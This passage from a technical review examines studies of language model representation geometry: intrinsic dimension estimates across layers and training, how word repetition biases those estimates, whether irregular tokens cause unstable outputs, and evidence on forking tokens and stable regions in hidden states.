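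The best match was the von Neumann entropy, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over directions. If p₁, p₂, … are the shares of the variance along the principal directions, the entropy is

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The entropy of the variance shares is zero if all the variance lies in one direction and log n if n directions share it equally. Four equal shares give 1.39, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.17. In all three models, the entropy rose and fell through the layers much as the dimension estimates did. Schulte and Rügamer found the same similarity in image networks.

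This comparison of curves doesn't prove that the spread of variance drives the estimates. The two quantities can also differ. For example, the circle of months has one dimension, but its ripples spread some variance over further directions.

Dimension estimates based on variance or on counting points can both rise while the true dimension stays the same, as happens when a sheet of paper is crumpled. Crumpling doesn't stretch the paper, so it is a Lipschitz map with L = 1, and the sheet remains two-dimensional. But its variance now extends in three directions instead of two. A ball wider than the folds also contains several layers of paper, so the number of points in it grows faster than r², and an estimate at that scale should rise. The requirement that estimates never rise from one network layer to the next, which Schulte and Rügamer propose for reliable estimators, is therefore right only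 for estimators of exact dimension.

### Dimension at a chosen scale

*Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2024) argues that a dimension estimate can mislead if it is reported without its scale. Its method, ABIDE, picks a scale for each point. It starts with a TwoNN estimate, then enlarges each neighbourhood until a statistical test detects a change in density. It re-estimates the dimension from these larger neighbourhoods and repeats the process until the estimate stabilises. On a slightly noisy curve, the estimate starts at about 2 and falls towards 1 as the neighbourhoods grow.

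In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) accept Schulte and Rügamer's distinction and use the layer profile to study geometry at a finite scale. To correct for the usual underestimation of dimension, they compare the distances and angles between neighbours with those in simulated balls of known dimension. The corrected estimates still rise and fall through the layers of four image networks, so underestimation alone doesn't create the profile. The size of the estimates is much less certain, because two versions of the correction, which treat the average angle between neighbours differently, give peak values 100 to 214 dimensions apart.

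### Signals during training

If a dimension estimate at a finite scale is useful, changes in it should coincide with changes in what a model can do. In *Less is More*, Ruppik and colleagues (2025) tested this during training. They ran TwoNN separately on a group of nearest neighbours around each hidden state in the last layer, then averaged the results.

In one experiment, they studied grokking, in which a model first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. They trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 197, so that 155 + 88 gives 46. They trained it on between 10% and 50% of all possible sums and repeated each setting with five random seeds. They estimated dimension from samples of up to 3,000 hidden states, using groups of 64 neighbours.

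Every model soon got nearly all its training sums right, so training accuracy couldn't be used to tell which ones would generalize. The average local dimension of every model rose for the first few thousand steps. It then dropped in the models that learned to solve new sums, at about the time their accuracy on those sums began to rise. The models trained on 10% or 15% of the sums didn't generalize within the 60,000 steps shown, and their dimension stayed mostly flat after the initial rise. The drop can therefore be used to detect generalization from the training data alone, though it gives little advance warning.

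The estimate also responded to other events in training:

- After fine-tuning on a set of dialogues, the local dimensions of a RoBERTa model fell by 1.19 standard deviations on similar dialogues. They changed by only about 0.1 on Wikipedia and Reddit text.
- In a model that tracks what a user wants during a conversation, the validation loss was lowest after 7,500 batches, which would suggest stopping there. The dimension kept falling until about 25,000 batches, and accuracy on new conversations levelled off at about the same time.
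- In an emotion classifier, the average dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 in the first round of training, then rose to about 8 as the model began to overfit. The rise wasn't purely a bad sign, because the classifier also got better at recognizing rare emotions.

Ruppik and colleagues say that only changes in the estimate matter, since its absolute value depends on the sample and the number of neighbours. Their results therefore don't conflict with Schulte and Rügamer's. Ruppik and colleagues show that the estimate is a useful signal, and it could be useful even if it reflects the spread of variance.

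*How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) gives direct evidence that the spread of variance matters for grokking. Kazanskii measured the spread in small networks with the participation ratio, which equals n if n directions share the variance equally, then added a penalty on variance outside a chosen number of directions. On modular addition, the penalty cut the average time to generalize from about 362,000 steps to about 7,000, though limits of eight directions or fewer worked less well than limits of 16 to 64. Without the penalty, the participation ratio in the deepest layer halved within the first 25,000 steps, at least 200,000 steps before the networks generalized.

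Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, reports the opposite order for another measure, the effective rank of the embedding table. In small networks trained on modular arithmetic, this rank was still three to five times its final value when the networks generalized, and it took at least 10,000 more steps to settle. The fall can therefore come long before generalization, at about the same time, or long after it, depending on what researchers measure and in which part of the network. The claim that dimension falls when a model generalizes is too vague to test unless it specifies both.

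### One word or many

A sample of hidden states usually contains some words many times and others only once. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Arwa Osman, Marco Baroni and Iuri Macocco show how much this repetition affects dimension estimates. They collected four-sentence passages from Wikipedia, cut each one off at a noun in the fourth sentence, and kept the hidden state at that noun. They built eleven samples of N = 10,000 passages each, varying the number of distinct nouns, n, from 1 to 10,000. Each noun appeared in m = N/n different passages. They used eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

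They estimated dimension with GRIDE, which here compares the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distance to the neighbour half as far down the list. Suppose that the states for each noun form a tight cloud, well away from the other clouds. A state then has m − 1 neighbours from its own cloud, and all the others are farther away. There are three cases:

- If k is less than m, both neighbours belong to the same noun, and the estimate describes how that noun's state varies with context.
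- If k is at least m but k/2 is less than m, the nearer neighbour belongs to the same noun and the farther one to a different noun, so the estimate mixes the two scales.
- If k/2 is at least m, both neighbours belong to other nouns, and the estimate describes how the vocabulary is laid out.

The change begins when m = k. Since m = N/n, this means

n = N/k

For k = 128, the formula gives 10,000/128, or about 78 nouns. The table shows cases above and below this number. The last column is the smallest possible share of other nouns among the 128 neighbours, which is 1 − (m − 1)/k, or zero if this is negative.

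| Distinct nouns | Passages per noun | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour | Share of other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | same noun | same noun | 0% |
| 50 | 200 | same noun | same noun | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | same noun | other noun | 23% |
| 250 | 40 | other noun | other noun | 70% |
| 1,000 | 10 | other noun | other noun | 93% |

Osman and colleagues' measurements in Qwen3-8B, their main model, fit this well. At k = 128, samples with up to 50 nouns had low estimates in every layer, and those with at least 250 had high ones. The sample with 100 nouns started near the low group and joined the high group in the last layers, where the clouds overlap more. They repeated this for six values of k from 16 to 512. Plotted against k/m, all six curves nearly coincided and rose between k/m = 1 and k/m = 2, as the formula predicts with no fitted parameters. The rise came at the same point in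 the other seven models, and it also appeared with the MLE estimator and with a mixture of nouns, verbs and other words.

Within the low group, fewer nouns gave higher estimates. Osman and colleagues suggest that a larger cloud reveals more of the ways a word can vary with context. The edge of the cloud could also explain the difference. With a single noun, 128 neighbours are about 1% of the cloud, but with 50 nouns they are 64%, so more neighbourhoods reach the edge, which lowers the estimate.

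### Nouns and prepositions

Osman and colleagues use parts of speech to show how this can mislead. In ordinary text, nouns had higher estimates than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B at k = 128. But the 10,000 noun samples contained more than 2,600 distinct words, averaging about four samples each, while the preposition samples contained about 43 words, averaging over 200 each. Most of the noun estimates therefore described the vocabulary, while many of the preposition estimates described the contexts of one word. The difference does not show that nouns have richer meanings.

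With both groups limited to 25 words with 400 samples each, the ranking reversed, and prepositions had the higher estimates. This makes sense if "of" appears in more varied contexts than a typical noun. The first comparison didn't match the groups on word and sample counts, though its measurements weren't wrong.

Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, also compared parts of speech, but within single documents of about 1,200 words and with ABIDE's adaptive neighbourhoods. In four models, the dimension around function words such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions tended to rise and fall in earlier layers than it did around content words. A simple classifier using only geometric measurements distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy. The researchers attribute these differences to grammar. But they didn't match the groups for how often words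 were repeated, and a document repeats "the" far more often than most nouns, so word frequency could explain some of the difference.

Matched sentences avoid much of this problem. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* compares sentences that differ only in their conjunctions, such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" and "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting". Both end with the same word, so the final word can't explain a difference in dimension. In all six models, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters, nesting the second clause with "that" raised the estimated dimension from around the middle layers onwards.

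Repetition is also less of a problem for Ruppik and colleagues, because they compare the same kind of text before and after training. But training could still move the clouds closer together or farther apart, so a change in their dimension estimate may come from the structure within clouds or from the spacing between them.

### Knees in hidden states

The same effect complicates any search for strata among hidden states. The sample of 100 nouns with 100 passages each is like a flat plain with 100 villages of 100 houses each. The villages are 5 km apart on a square grid, and the houses in each village are spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 0.5 km. The count starts from the centre of a village in the middle of the plain.

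| Distance (km) | Houses within it | Slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 900 | 3.2 |
| 16 | about 3,500 | 2.0 |

The slope falls when the ball grows past the edge of the village and rises when it reaches the neighbouring ones. Under Robinson and colleagues' decision rule, significant changes like these would count against both a manifold and a fibre bundle, even though the plain is two-dimensional everywhere. A knee in the curve for a hidden state may likewise mark the edge of one word's cloud rather than a boundary between strata.

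This doesn't explain the rejections in embedding tables, which have only one vector per token. It could affect the results for the coin-collecting game, where Curry and colleagues found that the slope fell and then rose in four of eight volume-growth curves. They took these as signs of lower-dimensional "flares" attached to the main body of points. But their 4,500 screen images came from 250 runs of about 18 images each, and successive images of the same room look much alike. The slope could also fall and then rise because a growing ball has passed the edge of a cluster of similar screens and later reached other points.

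If a word appears 100 times in the sample and the knee occurs when the ball holds about 100 states, the edge of the word's cloud is the likely cause. Researchers could also repeat the test on one sample of 10,000 different words, so that no word has a cloud, and on another of 10,000 contexts of one word, so that there is no second cloud to reach. A knee in either sample couldn't come from the edge of a word's cloud, though it could still come from clusters of texts on the same topic.

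## Whether irregular tokens make a model's output unstable

Robinson and colleagues predict that if two prompts have the same meaning but only one contains an irregular token, meaning one that failed their test, the response to that prompt will probably be less stable. On the poster for their 2025 paper, they say only that irregular tokens "may" cause instability, but they add that longer context and fine-tuning don't cure it. They support the prediction with two mathematical arguments and didn't measure any responses.

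### Whether longer context removes a singular point

Someone who reads "mole" in a sentence usually knows which meaning applies, so one might expect context to repair an irregular token. Robinson and colleagues argue that it can't do so for every length of context. Let T be the token space and T^w the space of all sequences of w tokens. The argument uses a lemma about products, where X × Y is the set of all pairs of a point in X and a point in Y:

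If X and X × Y are manifolds, then Y is a manifold.

With X as the sequences of w − 1 tokens and Y as one more token, the lemma implies that if T isn't a manifold, T^(w−1) and T^w can't both be manifolds. So at best, every other context length would be free of singular points.

The lemma is false for general spaces. In the 1950s, R. H. Bing constructed the "dogbone space" by shrinking certain arcs in ordinary three-dimensional space to points. The result isn't a manifold, but its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The proof of the lemma is circular. It treats the projection from X × Y to Y as a submersion, a kind of smooth map defined only between manifolds, and so assumes that Y is a manifold.

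The conclusion about tokens can still hold, because the irregularities in dispute are mostly differences of dimension. In the example of the wire glued to a paper disc, a second token inside the disc adds two dimensions. The space of such two-token sequences is therefore four-dimensional where the first token is on the disc and three-dimensional where it is on the wire, and these pieces meet where the first token is at the spot of glue. Further tokens add equally to both dimensions, so the difference remains however long the context is. This argument doesn't apply to the dogbone space, because that space has no pieces of different dimension.

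Sharp points survive too under the smooth definition of a manifold. Suppose that X × Y is a smooth manifold in the latent space, and replace the first member of every pair with one fixed point x₀:

(x, y) → (x₀, y)

This map is smooth, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. By a standard theorem, the image of a smooth manifold under such a map is a smooth manifold. The image here is a copy of Y, so Y is a smooth manifold. This version of the lemma doesn't require X to be a manifold, so it also removes the exception for every other length.

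Extra tokens therefore can't smooth out the sequence of input vectors. But the lemma doesn't apply inside the layers, where context has its effect and where Mabrok places the smooth manifold of hidden states.

### From the prompt to the output

Theorem 2 is meant to bridge this gap. It gives conditions under which a "generic" transformer produces a topological embedding of T^w in its output. A topological embedding may bend and stretch a shape but can't tear it or glue parts of it together, so singular points survive. The conditions are

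m > 2wd/ℓ and w ≥ m

Here m is the number of response tokens collected, w is the length of the context window, ℓ is the number of coordinates in the latent space, and d is the dimension of a "bounding manifold", a smooth manifold that contains all of T.

The factor of 2 comes from the rule that a shape of dimension n can generally avoid crossing itself in a space with more than 2n dimensions. For example, if two curves cross in a plane, a small push only moves the crossing, but in three dimensions it separates them. Sequences of w tokens have up to wd dimensions, and m response tokens provide mℓ numbers, so mℓ must be greater than 2wd.

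For Mistral-7B at the smaller radius, 2wd/ℓ is 2 × 4,096 × 48 / 4,096 = 96, so 97 response tokens are enough. For GPT-2 it is 2 × 1,024 × 389 / 768 ≈ 1,037.3, which would require 1,038 response tokens, but the window holds only 1,024. Robinson and colleagues repeat the calculation with the dimensions estimated at the larger radius.

| Model | ℓ | w | d, smaller radius | Tokens needed | d, larger radius | Tokens needed |
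|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 1,024 | 389 | 1,038 (fails) | 14 | 38 |
| Llemma-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,193 (fails) | 11 | 23 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 48 | 97 | 6 | 13 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 108 | 217 | 5 | 11 |

They conclude that singularities probably persist into the output of Mistral and Pythia, and that the same would hold for GPT-2 and Llemma if the true dimensions are lower than the small-radius estimates.

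The length of the window hardly matters, because w appears in both conditions. A suitable number of response tokens, m, exists only if twice the dimension, 2d, is less than the number of coordinates, ℓ. GPT-2 narrowly fails this condition, since 2 × 389 is 778 and it has 768 coordinates. When Quemy excluded the shortest tenth of its vectors, the estimated median dimension was 41, and 110 response tokens would then be enough. This correction therefore makes it easier for the theorem to apply, but it also removes most of the evidence for strata in GPT-2.

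These values of d are too low because they are medians, and the bounding manifold has to contain every token. It may even need more dimensions than any single piece. For example, no two-dimensional surface can contain both the disc and the upright wire. The condition allows Mistral up to 2,047 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room even though a quarter of its tokens have dimensions above 220. GPT-2 would fail by a wider margin than the medians suggest.

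The proof also has a gap. It relies on a theorem from *Probing the Topology of the Space of Tokens with Structured Prompts*, in which only the last token of the prompt varies. Robinson and colleagues say the theorem extends easily to prompts in which every token varies, but they don't write out the extension.

The earlier theorem also assumes that the model feeds each predicted vector back into itself unchanged. A real model instead picks one token and feeds back that token's vector, and a tiny change in the probabilities can change which token it picks. The theorem therefore describes an idealised sequence of vectors or probabilities rather than the text a user reads.

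### Whether trained transformers are generic

"Generic" here means that the conclusion holds for a residual set of smooth functions, which implies that every smooth function has a member of this set arbitrarily close to it. But transformers are a tiny family among all smooth functions, and the conclusion could fail for all of them. For example, a generic line in a plane misses the origin, yet every line that is a linear subspace passes through it.

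Training might also favour exceptions by bringing some tokens together, because a model predicts text better if it treats " color" and " colour" almost alike.

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2026) offers some reassurance because its proof is specifically about transformers. It shows that if a transformer starts from random parameters and trains by gradient descent, two different prompts almost surely never produce exactly the same hidden state at the last token. The proof requires smooth activation functions, and rounding the parameters to a few digits could break the guarantee.

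They also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, which makes about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Mistral-7B, the smallest distance between any two prompts was 0.002 after the first layer and 1.274 after the last, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001.

The proof makes it less likely that trained models merge tokens, but it doesn't show that they preserve the shape of T, because it covers only a finite set of prompts and not the continuous space around them. The proof also applies equally to every token, so if keeping prompts distinct made responses unstable, regular tokens would cause instability too.

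### Singular points and sudden changes

A model can preserve every singular point and still give stable answers. A response is unstable if a small change in the prompt causes a large change in the output. A topological embedding is continuous, so a small enough change in the input always causes a small change in the output, even at a singular point. For example, a function that returns its input vectors unchanged preserves every singular point, and its output changes only as much as its input does.

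Instability can also occur where the input has no singular points at all. The function

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1000x))

takes its inputs from a straight line, but its value rises from 0.7% at x = −0.005 to 99.3% at x = 0.005. What matters is how much the function stretches distances near a given input, and the shape of the set of inputs doesn't determine that.

Robinson and colleagues also argue that sharp bends make interpolation and projection unreliable. This is true of a program that moves a vector to the nearest point on a surface, because between the two arms of a hairpin, a tiny shift can change which arm is closer. But a language model doesn't do this with its input table. It looks up each prompt token's vector exactly, and in Pythia the next-token scores come from a separate output table, which the test didn't examine.

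They also expect irregular tokens to make outputs highly variable when a user repeats the same prompt. With a fixed prompt, a model computes the same probabilities each time, apart from small rounding differences that depend on the hardware, so most of the variation comes from random sampling. An irregular token would increase this variation if it made the probabilities more even, but neither the lemma nor Theorem 2 implies that it does.

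### Token geometry in Llemma's responses

The closest thing to an experiment is the study that recovered Llemma's token space from its responses. For each of the model's 32,016 tokens, the researchers cleared the context, prompted the model with that token and recorded the probabilities in its response. They repeated this to get stable estimates, and compared three ways of turning a response into coordinates:

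- the three highest probabilities at each of 30 positions, without regard to which tokens they belonged to, which gives 90 numbers
- the probability of every token in the vocabulary, combined over 30 positions
- the probability of every token at the first position only

The last two options took a lot of computation, so they compared all three on a sample of 200 tokens, half chosen at random and half with a known dimension below 5. They then estimated the dimension around each token from volume growth, as they had done for the embedding table.

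All three sets of coordinates separated the low-dimensional tokens from the random ones. The dimension estimates were noisier than those from the table and tended towards the overall median of about 10. *Probing the Topology of the Space of Tokens with Structured Prompts* also used the 90-number version to estimate dimensions for the whole vocabulary, and these matched the table's at larger radii. Together, these results are good evidence that some of the table's geometry affects what Llemma writes.

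The Llemma results give much less support to the claim that irregular tokens make output unstable. In the embedding table, most Llemma tokens have a curve that is steep at small radii and gentler at larger ones. For "}", the curve is nearly vertical at a distance of about 1.2. In the coordinates from the responses, the researchers couldn't clearly see separate slopes, so they gave each token a single dimension. They suggest that the structure at small radii is mostly noise with little effect on responses.

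If so, a knee between those two ranges may also have little effect. Sampling error could also have blurred the knees, so their absence doesn't prove that they don't affect the model.

The two papers also use incompatible dimensions for Llemma. The structured-prompt study assumed the bounding manifold had at most 28 dimensions, twice the team's highest 2024 estimate of 14. That requires more than 56 numbers per token, and the first option provides 90. The later paper gives Llemma a dimension of 4,096 at smaller radii, for which 90 numbers would be far too few. The experiment can therefore support the theorem only for the large-scale structure.

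The match between irregular tokens and unstable output may come partly from the kind of token rather than the geometry. Llemma's tokens with unusually low dimensions at small radii often contain spaces or non-printing characters, and such tokens might produce similar odd responses. One single-byte token produced a long row of zeros, and "}" produced only spaces. Repeating the comparison with only ordinary words would reduce this problem.

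The researchers conclude that tokens close together in the embedding table lead to similar responses. That is a kind of stability, though they didn't check whether it is weaker around irregular tokens.

### The missing experiment and simpler explanations

In the 2025 paper, Robinson and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test how irregular tokens affect the variability of responses, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment since. *TokenBlowUp* (2025) builds on their work and proposes a repair from algebraic geometry, which replaces a singular point with the set of directions that pass through it. This separates two lines that cross at the point, because they pass through it in different directions. The repair removes singular points, but it isn't evidence that they cause unstable answers.

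Irregular tokens are also too rare to be the main reason for prompt sensitivity, which affects ordinary prompts. Robinson and colleagues cite studies in which small changes in wording or layout altered models' responses, but those studies didn't sort prompts by whether they contained irregular tokens. GPT-2 has only about 66 such tokens. Even if all tokens were equally common, a prompt of 100 tokens would contain one of them about 12% of the time, and many of them, such as " laughable" and " handwritten", are fairly rare.

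Under-training, which Land and Bartolo tested directly, is a better explanation than irregularity for the nonsense that some "glitch tokens" produce. The poster suggests that irregularity may explain these tokens, but the best-known example in GPT-2, " SolidGoldMagikarp", isn't on the list of rejections. The list does include everyday words such as "Georgia", " playground" and " ears", which must have appeared many times in GPT-2's training data.

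For ordinary tokens, researchers can measure stability more directly at the output. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *How Stable is the Next Token?*, propose the Token Constraint Bound, which estimates how far the final hidden state can move before the model's main prediction changes significantly. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses the same measure and lists small input changes and computational noise as possible causes of such a move. The bound depends on the hidden state and the output table, so researchers can compute it without knowing whether any prompt token is irregular.

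A fair test would pair each irregular token with a regular one that is equally common, has a vector of similar length and plays the same grammatical role. Researchers would put both tokens in the same sentences, then compare the bound for each and how much the next-token probabilities change when the rest of the sentence is reworded. Under-trained tokens would form a separate group.

The experiment would need to allow for false positives. If about 165 of the 195 rejections in the four models are due to chance, only about 30 tokens are truly irregular, and averaging over all 195 would shrink any real effect to about 15% of its size. The effect should therefore be strongest for tokens with the smallest p-values, such as " Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2.

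## Whether the geometry explains stable generation and sudden changes of meaning

If a language model answers the same question ten times, the wording usually differs but the answer often stays the same. Occasionally, a single word changes the meaning of the text that follows. The smooth account explains these changes by saying that hidden states move gradually, and the text changes when a state crosses from one token region into another. In the stratified account, generation reaches branch points where pieces of the space join, and it can continue along more than one piece.

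### Crossing between token regions

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a story that opens with "Billy woke up in a". The next word could be "hotel" or "spaceship", and the rest of the story depends on which it is. Suppose the logit for " hotel" is higher than the logit for " spaceship" by a margin of 0.1. Then " hotel" is e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 times as probable, or 52.5% against 47.5% if there are no other candidates.

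The margin equals (w(hotel) − w(spaceship)) · h, so the distance from the hidden state h to the boundary between the two regions is the margin divided by the length of w(hotel) − w(spaceship). If that length is 4, the distance is 0.025. A shift of 0.05 straight towards the boundary moves h across it and gives " spaceship" a lead of 0.1. A program that always picks the most probable token now writes "spaceship". That word is part of the context at every later step, so a tiny shift in one hidden state leads to a different story.

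Many programs instead sample the next token at random, according to the model's probabilities. For them, the same shift only lowers the chance of "hotel" from 52.5% to 47.5%, and crossing the boundary has no special effect. The abrupt change comes from the random draw, which can pick the second most likely token even when the state is far inside the most likely token's region.

Mabrok measured margins on Wikipedia text in the same six models. The medians ranged from 0.49 for GPT-2 to 0.64 for OPT-1.3B, and 40 to 51% of the margins were below 0.5. A margin below 0.5 means the top token has a probability of at most 62%. If half the tokens in a 100-token answer are like this, sampling will almost never produce the same text twice. Stable answers therefore can't come from choosing the same tokens each time. Most of the alternative tokens must lead to the same answer, and token regions don't explain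 why.

The measured margins may be too low. In GPT-2, 95% of them were below 1.48. Any token with a probability above 82% has a larger margin than that, so at most 5% of the positions can have had a token that probable. This seems very few for encyclopedia articles, where the first part of a name or a long word often determines the next token.

### The expressibility gap

Mabrok calls the states with a margin below ε the expressibility gap, on the view that a finite vocabulary can't express them precisely. The name is a little misleading, because GPT-2 has a small margin after "See you" even though English has good words for each continuation and the speaker could mean any of them.

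Mabrok proves that on a smooth manifold the gap's share of the volume, η(ε), grows in proportion to ε when ε is small:

η(ε) ≈ cε

The gap is a thin strip along the boundaries between token regions, and doubling ε doubles the strip's width. The constant c depends on the total area of the boundaries and on how steeply the margin rises with distance from them.

To test this, Mabrok measured the share of hidden states with a margin below ε and plotted it against ε on logarithmic axes. The slopes for the six models were between 0.87 and 1.12, close to the predicted 1. Mabrok calls this the first empirical confirmation of a proved geometric theorem about language model representations.

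But almost any collection of margins would pass the test. Let f(m) be the probability density of the margins. If f is continuous and f(0) is above zero, the share of margins below a small ε is

∫₀^ε f(m) dm ≈ f(0) ε

and the slope on logarithmic axes is 1, whether or not there is a manifold. The table compares GPT-2's margins with the absolute values of random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, scaled to have the same median.

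| Share of values below | GPT-2's margins | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| 25% | 0.228 | 0.230 |
| 50% | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| 75% | 0.856 | 0.831 |
| 95% | 1.484 | 1.415 |

The random numbers follow the linear law and reproduce most of GPT-2's distribution, yet they involve no geometry. A stricter test would calculate c from the boundaries and compare it with the measured value. Mabrok instead uses the slope as a stand-in for c and takes OPT-1.3B's lower slope as a sign that its token regions are better arranged than GPT-2's. But on logarithmic axes, the slope is the exponent of ε, which the theorem sets to 1 for every model, and c determines the height of the line.

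Mabrok also compared the margin with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. The rank correlations were weak, between −0.16 and −0.23. This is partly because the margin depends only on the top two tokens, so a small margin can't distinguish a choice between two answers from a harmless choice among a thousand adjectives. For example, two words with 50% each and a thousand words with 0.1% each both give a margin of 0, but the entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 6.9 in the second.

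### Branch points in a theory of sense

*A Type Theory of Sense* (Poernomo, 2026) develops the idea of branch points most fully. A type theory is a formal logic in which every object has a type and a proof is itself an object. Poernomo's version describes the ways to complete a passage when the surrounding text is fixed. If a measuring instrument records no difference between any two completions, the passage is "canonical". If it records a difference between two completions, there is a "fork". A passage is "locked" if it is canonical and also has no way out, as when a model repeats itself endlessly.

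The theorems concern this logic and hold whether or not language models contain strata. One is that an instrument can't classify a passage as both canonical and forked. Another is that if an instrument separates two completions, every finer instrument does too. A finer instrument may also separate completions that look the same to a coarser one.

In a small illustration of the theory, Poernomo gave GPT-3.5 the sentence "We met them near the bank, just before sunset." Two of the sampled continuations were about a financial bank and two were about a riverbank. A separate embedding model turned each continuation into a vector, and Poernomo linked two continuations if their cosine distance was below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.60, the four formed two groups, one for each meaning. At 0.40 they were all separate, and at 0.70 they formed a single group. The distances imply that there are exactly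 two groups only for thresholds between about 0.59 and 0.65.

The distances show that the texts differ, which is already clear from reading them. But the distances come from finished texts and a different model, so they don't show whether GPT-3.5's hidden states passed through a place where two pieces join.

Poernomo warns that smoothness and unique continuation are separate properties, because many paths run through any point of a smooth surface. A place where the manifold hypothesis fails doesn't necessarily create a fork, so such places are only candidates for testing. Poernomo describes the empirical case as being at the pilot stage.

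### Forking tokens

Bigelow and colleagues looked for forks in the text itself. They had GPT-3.5 write an answer by always picking the most probable token. At every position, they replaced the original token with each alternative that had a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations for each. A second model extracted the final answers. They weighted these answers by the tokens' probabilities to get the distribution of final answers at each position, and used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in it.

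In one question, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until token 34. There the model wrote "Mia" and went on to name Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Almost every continuation after that token ended with the wrong answer. When the token was "Robin" instead, the distribution of final answers was completely different.

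They did this for 30 questions in each of seven tasks. The last column of the table gives the average chance of sampling a whole answer without picking a token that causes a large shift in the distribution. With two possible answers, a large shift means about 42 percentage points.

| Task | Answers with a sudden change | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (track a coin) | 0% | 20% |
| LastLetter (join the last letters of names) | 63% | 30% |
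| AQuA (mathematics) | 30% | 33% |
| GSM8k (mathematics) | 27% | 18% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 43% | 13% |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 32% | 26% |
| StoryCloze (stories) | 7% | 27% |

CoinFlip has no sudden changes but low survival, which can happen because small risks add up over many tokens. If each token has a 1% chance of a large shift, only 20% of 160-token answers avoid one, even though no position is riskier than the others.

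With 30 samples, however, the estimate for an answer whose true share is 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so some smaller jumps could be noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with two open 8-billion-parameter models. It used 200 samples for each alternative, and 1,000 for two questions. The curves became smooth almost everywhere, with sharp changes at only a few points, and the remaining noise shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as pure sampling noise should.

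The smooth stretches between detected jumps are good evidence of stability. With 5 samples, averaging over nearby tokens within these stretches was as accurate as taking about 22 times as many samples. This works only if most tokens leave the likely answers nearly unchanged. But the responses were short, at most 400 tokens for one model and 1,536 for the other, and multiple-choice questions have few possible outcomes.

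Forking tokens fit both the smooth and the stratified account, because they don't require any particular geometry. A lookup table that lists the probability of each next word after every possible beginning has no hidden states, but text generated from it would still continue differently after "hotel" than after "spaceship". Some change in probability is also unavoidable, because if a model starts with a 40% chance of giving an answer and ends up giving it, the probability must rise to 100%. The finding is that the rise is often concentrated in a few tokens.

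The decisive tokens don't always have unusually small margins either. In a physics question, GPT-3.5 gave "9" a 54% probability and "8" a 29% probability as the first digit of the answer. That margin, 0.62, is ordinary by Mabrok's figures. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that forks occur when a new token changes which of several underlying concepts best explains the text so far, and they don't propose a geometric cause.

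In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) linked forks to hidden states. They added steering vectors to a reasoning model's hidden states and found that the outcome was easier to change at tokens where the model was more uncertain. Their poster also lists linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the distribution of outcomes from the hidden states.

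Steering is an intervention, so it shows that hidden states influence the outcome. But the link with uncertainty would appear in almost any model, even one with a perfectly flat space, because a push of the same size changes an answer's probability more when that probability is near 50%. For example, a push that raises the log-odds by 0.5 moves an answer from 50% to 62%, but moves one at 95% only to 97%.

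### Stable regions in hidden states

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested how a model responds when its hidden state moves gradually from one prompt to another. They ran two prompts through the first layer and kept the hidden states at the last token, A and B. They then ran the first prompt again with A replaced by

A + α(B − A)

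for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final hidden state moved.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in". In Qwen2-0.5B, the final state hardly moved at the start and end but jumped near the middle. For a more similar pair, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final state moved at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the latent space contains large stable regions with sharp edges.

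The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. Untrained models had no jump. Results were similar in several other model families but not in Gemma.

This is better evidence for stable generation than the margins are. The later layers usually suppress a small error in an early hidden state, so it has little effect on the final one. This also changes the smooth account. Much of the abruptness here arises inside the layers, before the model picks a token, whereas the smooth account places the abrupt step at the end, when a state crosses into a new token region.

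The link with meaning is weaker. Several of the dissimilar pairs differ mainly in grammar, such as "he was" and "he had", so the edges may separate different next-token predictions rather than different ideas. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was also smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that better models distinguish more precisely even between similar prompts.

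Stable regions don't require strata, since a steep but smooth function of a single number has them too. The mixed states may also lie far from any state that real text produces, just as the midpoint of a straight line between London and Tokyo is deep underground. The experiment measures how the model responds to a change in its hidden state, not the shape of the set of real states.

### Paths through layers and sentences

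Three other studies follow hidden states along a path and find changes that resemble branches or switches.

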